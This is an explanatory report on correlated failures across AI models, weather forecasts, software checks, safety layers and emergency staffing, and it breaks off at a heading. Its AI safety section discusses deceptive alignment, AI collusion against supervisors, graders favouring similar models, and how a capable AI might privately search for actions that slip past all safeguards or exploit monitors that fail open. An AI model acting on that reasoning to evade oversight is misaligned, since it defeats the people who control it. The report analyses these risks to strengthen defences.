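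Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share at least one error. But if both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent, so this check can't detect the error.

Adding many more models does not remove the problem either. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers a standard set of mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted (5.2%). Voting among the models, or picking the most suitable one for each question, cannot solve those 17 problems because no model gives the correct answer.

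Correlations between pairs of AI models do not predict how often all 67 fail on the same problem. Chen fitted a Gaussian copula, the statistical model of dependence that banks used before 2008, to these correlations, and it predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2.3% of problems. A statistical model with much stronger tail dependence predicted 2.6%. Chen concludes that all the AI models fail on some problems for a common reason that pairwise correlations cannot reveal.

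That conclusion rests on only 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. A wrong answer key, or correct answers in a form the scoring program could not read, would also make every model appear to fail at once. Chen had already corrected one scoring fault that made some models look much worse than they were. Reading the 17 problems would be a better check than adding more models.

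### AI that writes, checks and tests the same software

Software teams normally rely on one person to write code, another to review it and a third to try to break it. AI can now do all three jobs, and sometimes the same model does them all. Ghanem worries that a model may miss the flaws it tends to produce.

Ghanem proposes a test that compares how often the reviewer misses flaws planted by someone else with how often it misses the writer's own. If the writer makes a serious error in 10% of programs and the reviewer misses 20% of planted flaws, then 2% of programs would go out with an error, assuming the two fail independently. If the reviewer misses 60% of the writer's flaws, the actual figure is 6%. The ratio between the two miss rates, here 3, shows how far the pair is from independence.

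Goel and colleagues have evidence that AI models grade more leniently when the answers come from models similar to themselves. They had nine models grade a range of other models' answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine graders gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

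In the final of a 2025 US government competition, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 artificial flaws, along with 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. The competition measured only how well AI finds flaws from other sources, which is half of Ghanem's ratio. Nobody has yet measured whether one model's failures coincide across all three jobs, and Ghanem presents the claim that they do as a hypothesis.

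Checks that meet existing standards could still miss a shared mistake. The engineering standard for independent software checks requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer, but two companies can meet all three requirements and still license the same model. Conventional tools, such as a program that feeds in random data and detects crashes, are more independent because they do not rely on a language model's judgement. However, such a program cannot determine whether the specification describes the right behaviour, so a shared misreading could still pass.

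### When a more accurate algorithm gives worse results

The problems so far involve errors that AI systems share. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can lower the quality of decisions even in ordinary conditions and even when the algorithm is better than what it replaces.

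In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Under one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, a firm's own ranking might put the best candidate first 57% of the time, while a shared algorithm might do so 60% of the time. The two people hired are worth 12.41 in total on average if both firms use their own rankings, and 12.36 if both use the algorithm.

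The loss comes from the second hire, because if the algorithm has ranked the wrong person first, the second firm gets the next name on the same faulty list. An independent ranking would give that firm another chance to spot the best candidate. Yet neither firm gains by going back to its own ranking, because the algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does.

The loss in this example is under half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that in a much more general version, with any number of firms and algorithms, free choice always achieves at least half of the best possible total value. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof assumes that each ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a ranking is badly biased, the loss has no such limit.

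Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that separate algorithms would make correlated errors anyway, so replacing them with one loses less than the 2021 model implies. In its simulations, a single algorithm that averaged the estimates of many independent ones chose better candidates than the separate algorithms. The paper also points out that monoculture does not leave more people unemployed if the number of jobs is fixed.

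Much of this defence does not apply to critical services. When a firm makes a hiring mistake, it usually loses one good employee, and somebody else gets the job. Utilities that rely on the same faulty forecast can all run short of power together, and the total damage has no fixed limit. An averaged forecast would probably be more accurate on most days, but its remaining errors would affect every utility at once. Hedden and Raghavan deal mainly with average quality, but for a power grid, performance on the worst day may matter more.

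### Flaws in shared code

Shared code can expose many services at once even if no AI model makes a mistake. Ghanem recalls that Geer and colleagues argued in 2003 that if many computers run the same operating system, one flaw exposes them all. The same is true of a software library that hospitals, utilities and weather services all use.

Sharing code also helps defenders, because one fix can protect every service that installs it. If each service ran its own code, attackers and defenders would both have to search each one separately for flaws. AI can help with the repairs. In the 2025 competition, the AI systems fixed 11 of the 18 previously unknown flaws they found in real software.

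A software fix doesn't protect a system until its operator installs it. If a serious flaw became public before then, cautious operators might restrict access to their services until they could install the fix. Unrelated organisations that depended on the same code could all do this within the same few days, even if nobody attacked them.

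## How AI forecasts perform in record-breaking weather

Distribution shift is a change in conditions that takes an AI model outside the range of data it was trained on. It can be a common cause of failure because one unprecedented event can affect many models on the same day, even if they come from different companies and run in different buildings. Language models often share errors on ordinary questions, but distribution shift could also cause models that seldom fail together in normal conditions to do so.

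Weather forecasting provides the best measurements of this. Weather records are broken somewhere every year, and researchers can compare AI forecasts with those of physics-based models, which solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. Many services also act on the same forecast. In the imaginary city, dispatch uses tomorrow's temperature to estimate demand for air conditioning, hospitals use it to plan staffing, and the warning service compares it with a danger level. If the forecast is 3°C too low, all three prepare for a cooler day than the one that comes.

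### Smaller errors on most days, larger ones on record days

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three such AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

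For each small square of land and each calendar month, the team found the most extreme values between 1979 and 2017, then looked for more extreme values in 2018 and 2020. For 2020, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer weather events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares.

Over the whole of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every lead time, especially in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated those that occurred. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if there were a soft ceiling near the highest value in the training data. HRES also underestimated large heat and wind records, but by much less.

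Weather that breaks a local record can still be within a global model's training range. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was about twice the highest amount in the region's training data. GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead, apparently because similar storms had happened elsewhere. When researchers trained another model, FourCastNet, on data without strong tropical cyclones, it forecast the strongest ones poorly.

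### Why a forecast of the average misses records

Two studies from October 2026 dispute the idea that AI models in general cannot forecast records: Wessel, Spuler and colleagues' *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues' *Beyond the record*. Both point out that the models in Zhang's study give a single value that estimates the average of the outcomes that could follow from today's weather.

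Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C. The best forecast is the average, 40°C, and its errors cancel out over many such days. The errors no longer cancel out if a researcher looks only at record-breaking days.

| Old record | Temperatures that break it | Their average | Error of the 40°C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39°C | 40, 42 and 44°C | 42°C | 2°C too low |
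| 41°C | 42 and 44°C | 43°C | 3°C too low |
| 43°C | 44°C | 44°C | 4°C too low |

The forecast predicts the average as well as possible, but it still underestimates the records, and it underestimates higher records by more. Errors that grow with the size of the record therefore don't by themselves show that a model has a ceiling.

This effect doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES picked one of the five temperatures at random, its forecasts would also average 40°C on the days that reached 44°C, so something else must raise them on record days. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES's forecast was above the average of ECMWF's other physics-based runs for more than 80% of heat records. They attribute this to HRES being a single physical run, which does not shrink towards the average. But a run picked at random would also be a single run, and it would be above the average only about half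 the time. HRES's finer resolution may be part of the reason.

### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

An ensemble is a set of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the ensemble gives a 20% chance of a new one, even if its average is well below the record. Most weather services use physics-based ensembles, and AI versions now exist.

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The share was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

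Weather services usually correct the raw output of physics-based models for known errors. A simple statistical correction reduced the share of records that the physics-based ensemble missed to 9–16%, about the same as the AI ensembles. But the corrected ensemble forecast about 40% more records than occurred. Three days ahead, it improved on the raw ensemble by 14% on a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms, compared with 21% for WeatherGen and 24% for WeatherNext 2.

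The study includes London on 19 July 2022, the day heat disabled both data centres at Guy's and St Thomas'. Every forecast in the physics-based ensemble underestimated the temperature in the middle of that day, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

The AI ensembles also did better when compared with readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are probably unavoidable, because a station measures one spot and each forecast value covers a square roughly 25 km wide.

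Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, again for 2022, at lead times of two to ten days. They used a score that covers both the chance of a record and its size. For heat records two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one. For records broken by at least two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes, the advantage rose to 55–62%. But only 28 readings that year were that extreme, and neighbouring ones may come from the same heatwave. The advantage grew partly because the physics-based ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times too often.

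A model can get a better overall score for record weather while doing worse on the records that occur. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record was set, because it assigned less probability to records that did not occur. When records were set, its forecasts were about 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. The other three AI ensembles improved in both situations. Scoring only the cases in which records were set would also be misleading, since a model could do well by forecasting extremes every day. Still, having had fewer false alarms earlier in the summer does not help a hospital that is short of staff on a record day.

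### Wind, longer lead times and reference data

The AI ensembles' advantage is less consistent for wind. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' study, three of the four scored 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble on wind records two days ahead, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. For the most extreme wind ten days ahead, two of those three also scored about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. The advantage for heat records shrank to 2–10% at ten days.

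Results also depend on which data researchers treat as the truth. The two usual choices are ERA5 and the data HRES starts its forecasts from. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES data, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The HRES data have finer detail, which matters most in mountains and along coasts.

Van Velthoven's team re-examined the single-value models for 2020. They kept the forecasts and the set of records the same and changed only the data used to measure the errors. These are the typical errors two days ahead:

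| Records and reference data | GraphCast | HRES |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, measured against ERA5 | 1.42°C | 2.27°C |
| Heat, measured against HRES data | 1.40°C | 0.87°C |
| Wind, measured against ERA5 | 1.59 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Wind, measured against HRES data | 1.51 m/s | 1.16 m/s |

For heat, either model can win. For wind, HRES wins both times, so Zhang's finding is more secure there.

Zhang and colleagues compared each model with the data closest to its own, using ERA5 for the AI models and the HRES data for HRES. They also tested a version of GraphCast adapted to the HRES data. Its training included data from 2020, one of the test years, which should have helped it, but HRES still did better on the records. The choice of reference data therefore may not explain the whole difference. However, HRES may have an advantage when compared with data from its own forecasting system.

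*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical correction to all single-value forecasts before scoring them. After correction, the AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than the physics-based HRES forecasts. The correction uses the same data as the test, so forecasters might not get the same improvement on future records.

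Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 earlier studies and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models do. They add that almost all of the tests on records used single-value AI models, and that many of the tests of AI ensembles were run by the ensembles' own developers. The review covers only published journal articles, so it leaves out the two October studies. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing AI ensembles too.

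The best current evidence on heat therefore favours AI ensembles over the physics-based ensemble, but it comes from a single year. The summer of 2026 could be a harder test. ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026) reports that the June heatwave broke all-time temperature records in several central and northern European countries.

### Whether models miss the same records

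An AI ensemble can outperform a physics-based one and still fail at the same time as other AI ensembles. Suppose two AI ensembles each miss 15% of heat records, a rate within the range Wessel and colleagues found. Both will miss about 2% of records if their misses are independent, and 15% if their misses always coincide. Neither October study measured how often the misses coincide.

Zhang and colleagues found that the three single-value AI models tended to forecast records at the same times and places. They infer that the models also make errors on the same events, possibly because they share training data. The agreement is weak evidence of shared errors, since accurate models would also agree.

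Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, split the errors of ten AI weather models, over 30 starting dates, into a part common to all ten and a part specific to each model. For temperature near the ground, the common part made up about 56% of the total error one day ahead and stayed above 53% up to 15 days ahead. If the models' errors were unrelated and similar in size, the common part would be about 10%.

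Garg and colleagues attribute most of the error the models share to the limits of predicting a chaotic atmosphere, which would affect any model. All ten models also started from the same ERA5 data. The study includes no physics-based model for comparison, so it can't show how much of the shared error comes from shared training.

The ten models' errors were less alike in extreme heat. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, Aurora, a Microsoft model, underestimated temperatures by an extra 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation the heat rose above normal, while AIFS had almost no such error. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, all ten models underestimated the cold, by 0.34–0.56 on the same measure. A second model might therefore have helped in the heatwave but would have helped much less in the freeze.

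An error in ERA5 is a rare example of how a fault in shared data affects a model. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports that ERA5 is much too warm over the Ethiopian Highlands on about 7% of mornings. Some weather stations there often skip their 9 a.m. report and send one at noon instead. ERA5's system normally rejects the noon reading as implausible, but when it accepts one, it treats the noon temperature as the 9 a.m. temperature.

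GraphCast's forecasts on those mornings were up to 5°C cooler than ERA5, and they were right. On other mornings they were 0.14°C too warm on average, possibly because of the faulty data. So GraphCast reproduced very little of the error. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one model and one fault, which was easy to detect because it came and went and did not match the temperatures higher up. A constant error would probably be harder for a model to filter out.

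To measure the effect of shared training data, researchers could train copies of one model on different weather agencies' reconstructions of past weather and count how often the copies fail to predict the same record-breaking events. Even then, the forecasts might not be fully independent, because they could start from the same estimate of the current weather. The AI and physics-based ensembles in Wessel's study all started from ECMWF's. A city that buys an AI forecast as a backup may still depend on that estimate.

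### When electricity demand changed everywhere

Models with separate training data can also fail together if conditions change for all of them at once. This happened to electricity forecasts in the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 lockdowns closed offices and factories within days. The International Energy Agency reported that demand fell by 20% or more in several countries during full lockdowns, and that weekday demand began to look like Sunday demand. Models that had learned how demand depends on temperature and the day of the week kept forecasting normal weekday demand, which was too high.

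Most grids coped, partly because too much generating capacity is easier to manage than too little. Forecasters also had time to adjust their models, because the new pattern lasted for weeks. In an extreme heatwave, demand could instead be higher than forecast, and the peak might pass before anyone had retrained a model.

Published tests of grid-load models provide little evidence of how they perform in record-breaking weather. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) tested several models on the Texas grid in 2024–2025, and the best had an average error of 1.18%. It also tested them on hours that a statistical filter identified as unusual, but those hours were not necessarily during heatwaves.

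*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) covers heatwaves and cold snaps, using data up to 2023. However, it defines these as any run of three or more days in the most extreme 5% for the month, so extreme weather makes up 6–10% of the test hours. A model's training data will include many such days but may include nothing comparable to a record-breaking day.

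### From forecasts to decisions

The harm done by forecast errors depends on how people use the forecast, so even a perfect measure of error would not show it. One study in Messori and colleagues' review estimated the economic value of AIFS and HRES forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. HRES detected more of the extremes, which made it more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the possible loss. AIFS was more valuable where protection is expensive, because it gave fewer false alarms. A city deciding whether to open a cooling centre might therefore prefer HRES, while a utility deciding whether to start a costly reserve plant might prefer AIFS.

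That study assumes that users always weigh costs against losses, but real decisions can be better or worse. In July 2022 the UK's Met Office issued its first red warning for extreme heat four days before the peak in London, although the physics-based ensemble was still too cool the day before the peak. People had enough information to act without an exact forecast. An error of two or three degrees might matter more for an AI-run dispatch system that orders power for the predicted temperature.

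None of these studies tests what happens when a utility, a hospital and a warning service all act on the same wrong forecast. Researchers could replay past record-breaking days through the software each one uses and count how often all three would have prepared too little.

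## Whether AI safety methods fail under the same conditions

An AI system that acts on a wrong forecast may do no harm if a safeguard stops it in time. Developers also need safeguards against systems that pursue the wrong aims or follow an attacker's instructions. They train models to behave well, monitor what the models read and write, study their internal activity, and ask people to approve risky actions.

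The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concludes that all current techniques are flawed but that layering them can give much stronger protection. According to the online magazine Foom, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety documents that mention plans to use layering, or defence in depth. How much layering helps depends on how often the layers fail under the same conditions.

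### How the layers fall short

Almost all leading models have had adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to resist. Attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also found that interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, had rarely been used in production systems.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that directly compared human review with automated monitoring. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command among routine requests. Anthropic then used an automated check to review the same commands.

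| | Check blocked the command | Check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so using both would still have missed 110. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of them. Some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

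Human reviewers also got worse with repetition, with testers refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers might have taken more care with their own projects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its check works, but it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. People also seem to review plans more carefully than individual requests, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual requests.

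### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether different alignment techniques, which aim to stop AI systems from causing harm, are likely to fail in the same conditions. They presented the paper at a conference in 2026. It covers seven techniques:

- **Human feedback** rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
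- **AI feedback** uses another model to rate the answers according to written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
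- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They chose seven that could affect many techniques, then used arguments and earlier research to judge which techniques each one threatens. Human feedback, for example, depends on people recognising good answers, so it could fail once a model's work is too advanced for them to assess. Representation engineering does not rely on people judging answers, but a model that had already learned to deceive might be able to trick it.

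| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more money or performance than developers will accept | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending early in training to share people's aims | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
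| AI systems collude against the people supervising them | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour elsewhere | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models behave dangerously in situations unlike their training | All except Scientist AI | |

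AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap most, with the same six failure modes. Human feedback has five of those six, so if a developer combined all three techniques, they might still all fail under any of five conditions. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the training process that all three share. The techniques also appeal to developers because they are cheap and easy to combine.

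Scientist AI's failure modes overlap least with those of the other techniques. Its only definite failure mode in the table is cost, which it shares with iterated amplification. Cost differs from the other failure modes because a technique that developers refuse to pay for gives no protection under any conditions. The paper's text and table are inconsistent in places. The text counts extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI and suggests that iterated amplification is prone to deception and collusion, but the table does neither.

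### What the comparison can support

This analysis is conceptual and does not measure failure rates. Dung and Mai call it exploratory and say that neither list is exhaustive. Counting shared failure modes also gives a likely condition the same weight as an unlikely one.

Techniques that share a failure mode do not necessarily all fail when the condition arises, just as some of the city's services could keep working in a year of extreme heat. The table does not show how often the techniques would fail together, so Foom goes further than the paper when it reports that conventional methods "all tend to fail simultaneously" in certain scenarios.

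Dung and Mai's analysis is more useful for deciding what to study next. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails alongside existing techniques. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a technique that fails 20% of the time, but independently, reduces the chance that both fail to 2%. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing safeguard also fails, reduces it to 5%. The less reliable technique is the better addition here, but it would be the worse one if it failed more than half the time.

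Debate and representation engineering look promising as a pair because dangerous behaviour in unfamiliar situations is the only failure mode in the table that they definitely share. Dung and Mai want more research on whether debate can work within standard training. They suggest public funding for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, since companies may not want to bear the cost. They also call for research on how models behave outside their training conditions, because dangerous behaviour there threatens six of the seven techniques.

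Dung and Mai cover only training and design methods, leaving out monitoring and safety tests. They expect methods like monitoring and testing to be valuable additional layers because these work so differently from the methods they cover.

### A system that looks for the gaps

A reader commenting on Foom's article objected that correlations between failure modes do not matter against an intelligent adversary, which can make otherwise unrelated failures happen at the same time. A capable AI system with harmful aims might look for an action that every safeguard would miss, whereas heat disables both the cooling plant and its spare only if it happens to reach a temperature at which both fail. The article's author agreed that the criticism was valid.

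Three independent safeguards that each miss 1% of harmful actions would together miss one in a million, but a system that could privately test a million different actions would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets past all three. Failure rates from accidents are therefore a poor guide to such a system's chances of success. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports that a rule-based filter and an AI judge missed dangerous actions almost independently, while pairs of AI judges often missed the same ones. Yang warns that these results do not carry over to an adversary that adapts.

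Defenders of layered safeguards reply that the system would not know every safeguard and could not test them all without raising an alarm. If operators shut the system down after its first blocked attempt, its chance of success in the same example would be one in a million. Some safeguards also limit a system's memory or computing power, which would make the search harder.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether the system can practise getting past the safeguards unnoticed. The objection is strongest when the safeguards are public, or when the monitor is a copy of the system, because the system could then predict its judgements. The reply is strongest when operators keep some safeguards secret and respond to every alarm. It is much weaker if they treat blocked attempts as routine, because a coding agent that tries another route after each block then gets many attempts.

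Anthropic's tests show that closing known gaps in an automated check can also stop some attacks that the defenders have not seen. Apollo Research, a UK safety company, found attacks that got past the check, and Anthropic used them to improve it. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those that the earlier version had missed. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attackers in these tests were outside researchers, not the AI system itself.

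In another test, none of the attacks hidden in web pages and other material succeeded against three Claude models using the check. The attacks' designers had tuned them against an older model, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who can study their target. It also reveals little about the check's effect, because only about 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the models without it.

Overlap between safeguards matters even against an adversary. An attacker can defeat every layer with a single trick if they all share a weakness, but must find one action that exploits all the weaknesses if they differ. The reader who raised the objection also conceded that the analysis might help with current systems, whose failures may not involve a deliberate search for gaps.

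### Safeguards without power or staff

Monitoring software needs servers, human reviewers need a working connection, and a remote shutdown command needs a network. Any of these can fail in a heatwave while the AI system keeps running.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault puts it into a harmless state. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so the train stops if a hose bursts. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its flight controls must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working safely after a fault. An AI system that keeps running after losing its monitor is neither fail-safe nor fail-operational, unless another safeguard takes over.

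Commercial AI services differ in what they do when a safety check fails. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, requests to Gemini models continue unscreened if the screening service is unreachable or has an error. Microsoft's content filter also lets requests through if it is down or too slow, but the response includes an error message, so the customer's software could detect the problem and stop. Anthropic's check on Claude Code denies an action if it cannot produce a verdict.

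Letting a few chatbot answers through unscreened may do little harm, and customers want the service to stay available. Doing the same in software that controls a power grid would be more dangerous. A sudden rise in demand during an emergency could also slow the filter, so more requests would go unscreened.

Putting the monitor in a separate data centre can make the model more likely to run unmonitored. If the model and its monitor are each unavailable 1% of the time, independently, the model runs unmonitored 0.99% of the time. If they are only ever unavailable together, because they share a power supply, the model never runs unmonitored. Separation helps if the model stops whenever it loses contact with the monitor, although the service then stops more often.

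Safeguards trained into a model need no separate power or staff, so they remain when safeguards outside the model are lost. But the techniques developers can now most easily use to train them share many failure modes. A disaster may also create situations unlike any in the model's training, which threatens six of Dung and Mai's seven techniques. The trained safeguards could therefore be more likely to fail when the outside ones are already gone, though nobody has measured how often this would happen.

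### When stopping is dangerous

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog that delayed some replies.

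A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive eight. If a power cut raises the number to 20, 300 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the next car to ask for help will wait half an hour for an answer. Each car has a human safeguard that works well on an ordinary day, but all the cars share the same staff.

Waymo told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also announced a software update to help the cars cross such junctions "more decisively". This should keep traffic moving, but if the cars request help less often, they will also make more decisions without it in an emergency. Axios warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University,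 said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

The same choice applies to shutdown procedures. A system that stops only when operators send a command will keep running if the network fails, while one that needs a regular signal from them to continue will stop. The second design is safer if the system misbehaves, but it makes the service depend on the network.

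If the imaginary city's dispatch system keeps running without supervision, nobody may catch a bad decision, but if it simply stops during a heatwave, homes could lose their air conditioning. It can stop safely only if a simpler controller or a trained crew is ready to run the grid.

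## When the people who would take over are also affected

An automated system's fallback is the people, skills and equipment that take over when it stops. A heatwave severe enough to shut down a data centre can also keep those people away from work. If the automation has been reliable for years, the people who do arrive may also be out of practice.

### What software still needs from people

Someone has to replace a burnt-out transformer and drive diesel to a hospital's generator. Grid crews also operate switching equipment on site, for example to make a line safe to repair. Software can recommend cutting power to a district or telling residents to boil their water, but usually an official with legal authority has to order it. People also deal with cases nobody planned for. In the Dutch data centre outage of July 2026, cooling water flowed again only after staff switched the pumps to manual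 control.

In *Institutions* (2006), a chapter of its pandemic plan, the U.S. government told organisations to list vital systems that need regular hands-on maintenance. It also told them to decide in advance who would take over each manager's authority, and to consider spreading those successors across different places.

Deliveries depend on people too. *Pandemic Impacts to Lifeline Critical Infrastructure* (2015), a note by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), warns that absences among rail workers could delay freight and affect many other services. Ambulance and fire services keep small stocks of fuel, oxygen and medical supplies. Because they are also small customers, they often struggle to get these goods when demand suddenly rises.

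### Why staff stay away

Deaths account for very little of the staff absence that planners expect in a pandemic. The 1918 influenza killed about 0.5% of the US population, but the US government told employers to plan for up to 40% of staff to be absent for about two weeks at the peak of a severe pandemic. Most of them would be ill, in quarantine, looking after sick relatives or children, or staying at home because they felt safer there.

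In a heatwave, deaths would probably reduce staffing even less, because most victims are old. But workers may have frail parents to look after, or may take their families somewhere cooler. Others will be ill or exhausted after several hot nights, or unable to work safely in an uncooled building.

A heatwave can also break equipment and keep repair crews away in the same week, whereas a pandemic leaves power lines and computers undamaged. But heatwaves are usually shorter and cover a smaller area, so crews from elsewhere may be able to help. DHS warns that a pandemic may limit such help because it affects so many places. A heatwave that covers several countries could limit it too.

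### Planned and actual absence

British planners assumed lower absence than American planners did. The UK government advised employers to plan for up to 15% of staff being absent at the peak, on top of normal absence, but for 30% in small critical teams. One reason to treat small teams differently is that chance alone can leave a large share of the team absent. If each of three dispatch engineers independently has a 15% chance of being absent, there is a 39% chance that at least a third of the team is missing.

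A review described by DHS found surveys suggesting that 40–50% of health workers and emergency responders might not report for work in a pandemic. But the reviewers found no consistent historical precedent for absence rates that high, and the officials they interviewed disagreed about whether to expect them.

Absence in English hospitals during COVID-19 was much lower. Staff sickness was about 6% in April 2020 and just under 7% in January 2022, according to National Health Service figures, compared with 4–5% in ordinary years. These are national averages that leave out people who were isolating or caring for relatives, so some wards were much shorter of staff. Grid and water utilities rarely publish comparable figures, and some took unusual precautions. New York's grid operator, for example, had a few dozen staff live at its control centres in spring 2020.

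The 40% figure is therefore a cautious planning assumption, and staff absence in English hospitals overall stayed well below it during COVID-19. But a much smaller loss of staff can be serious if demand rises at the same time. If a fifth of nurses are absent and the number of patients rises by half, each remaining nurse has almost twice the usual workload.

Extreme heat also limits how much work the remaining staff can do outdoors. China requires employers to stop outdoor work when the temperature reaches 40°C. The United Arab Emirates bans work in direct sun in the early afternoon during summer but exempts urgent repairs to water and power supplies, even though the heat is still dangerous for the crews doing them. NIOSH, the US workplace-safety research institute, recommends reducing heavy work to as little as 15 minutes in each hour as conditions get hotter. At that rate, a repair that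 normally takes four hours would take one crew 16 hours, or need four crews working in turn.

### Doctors before and after AI

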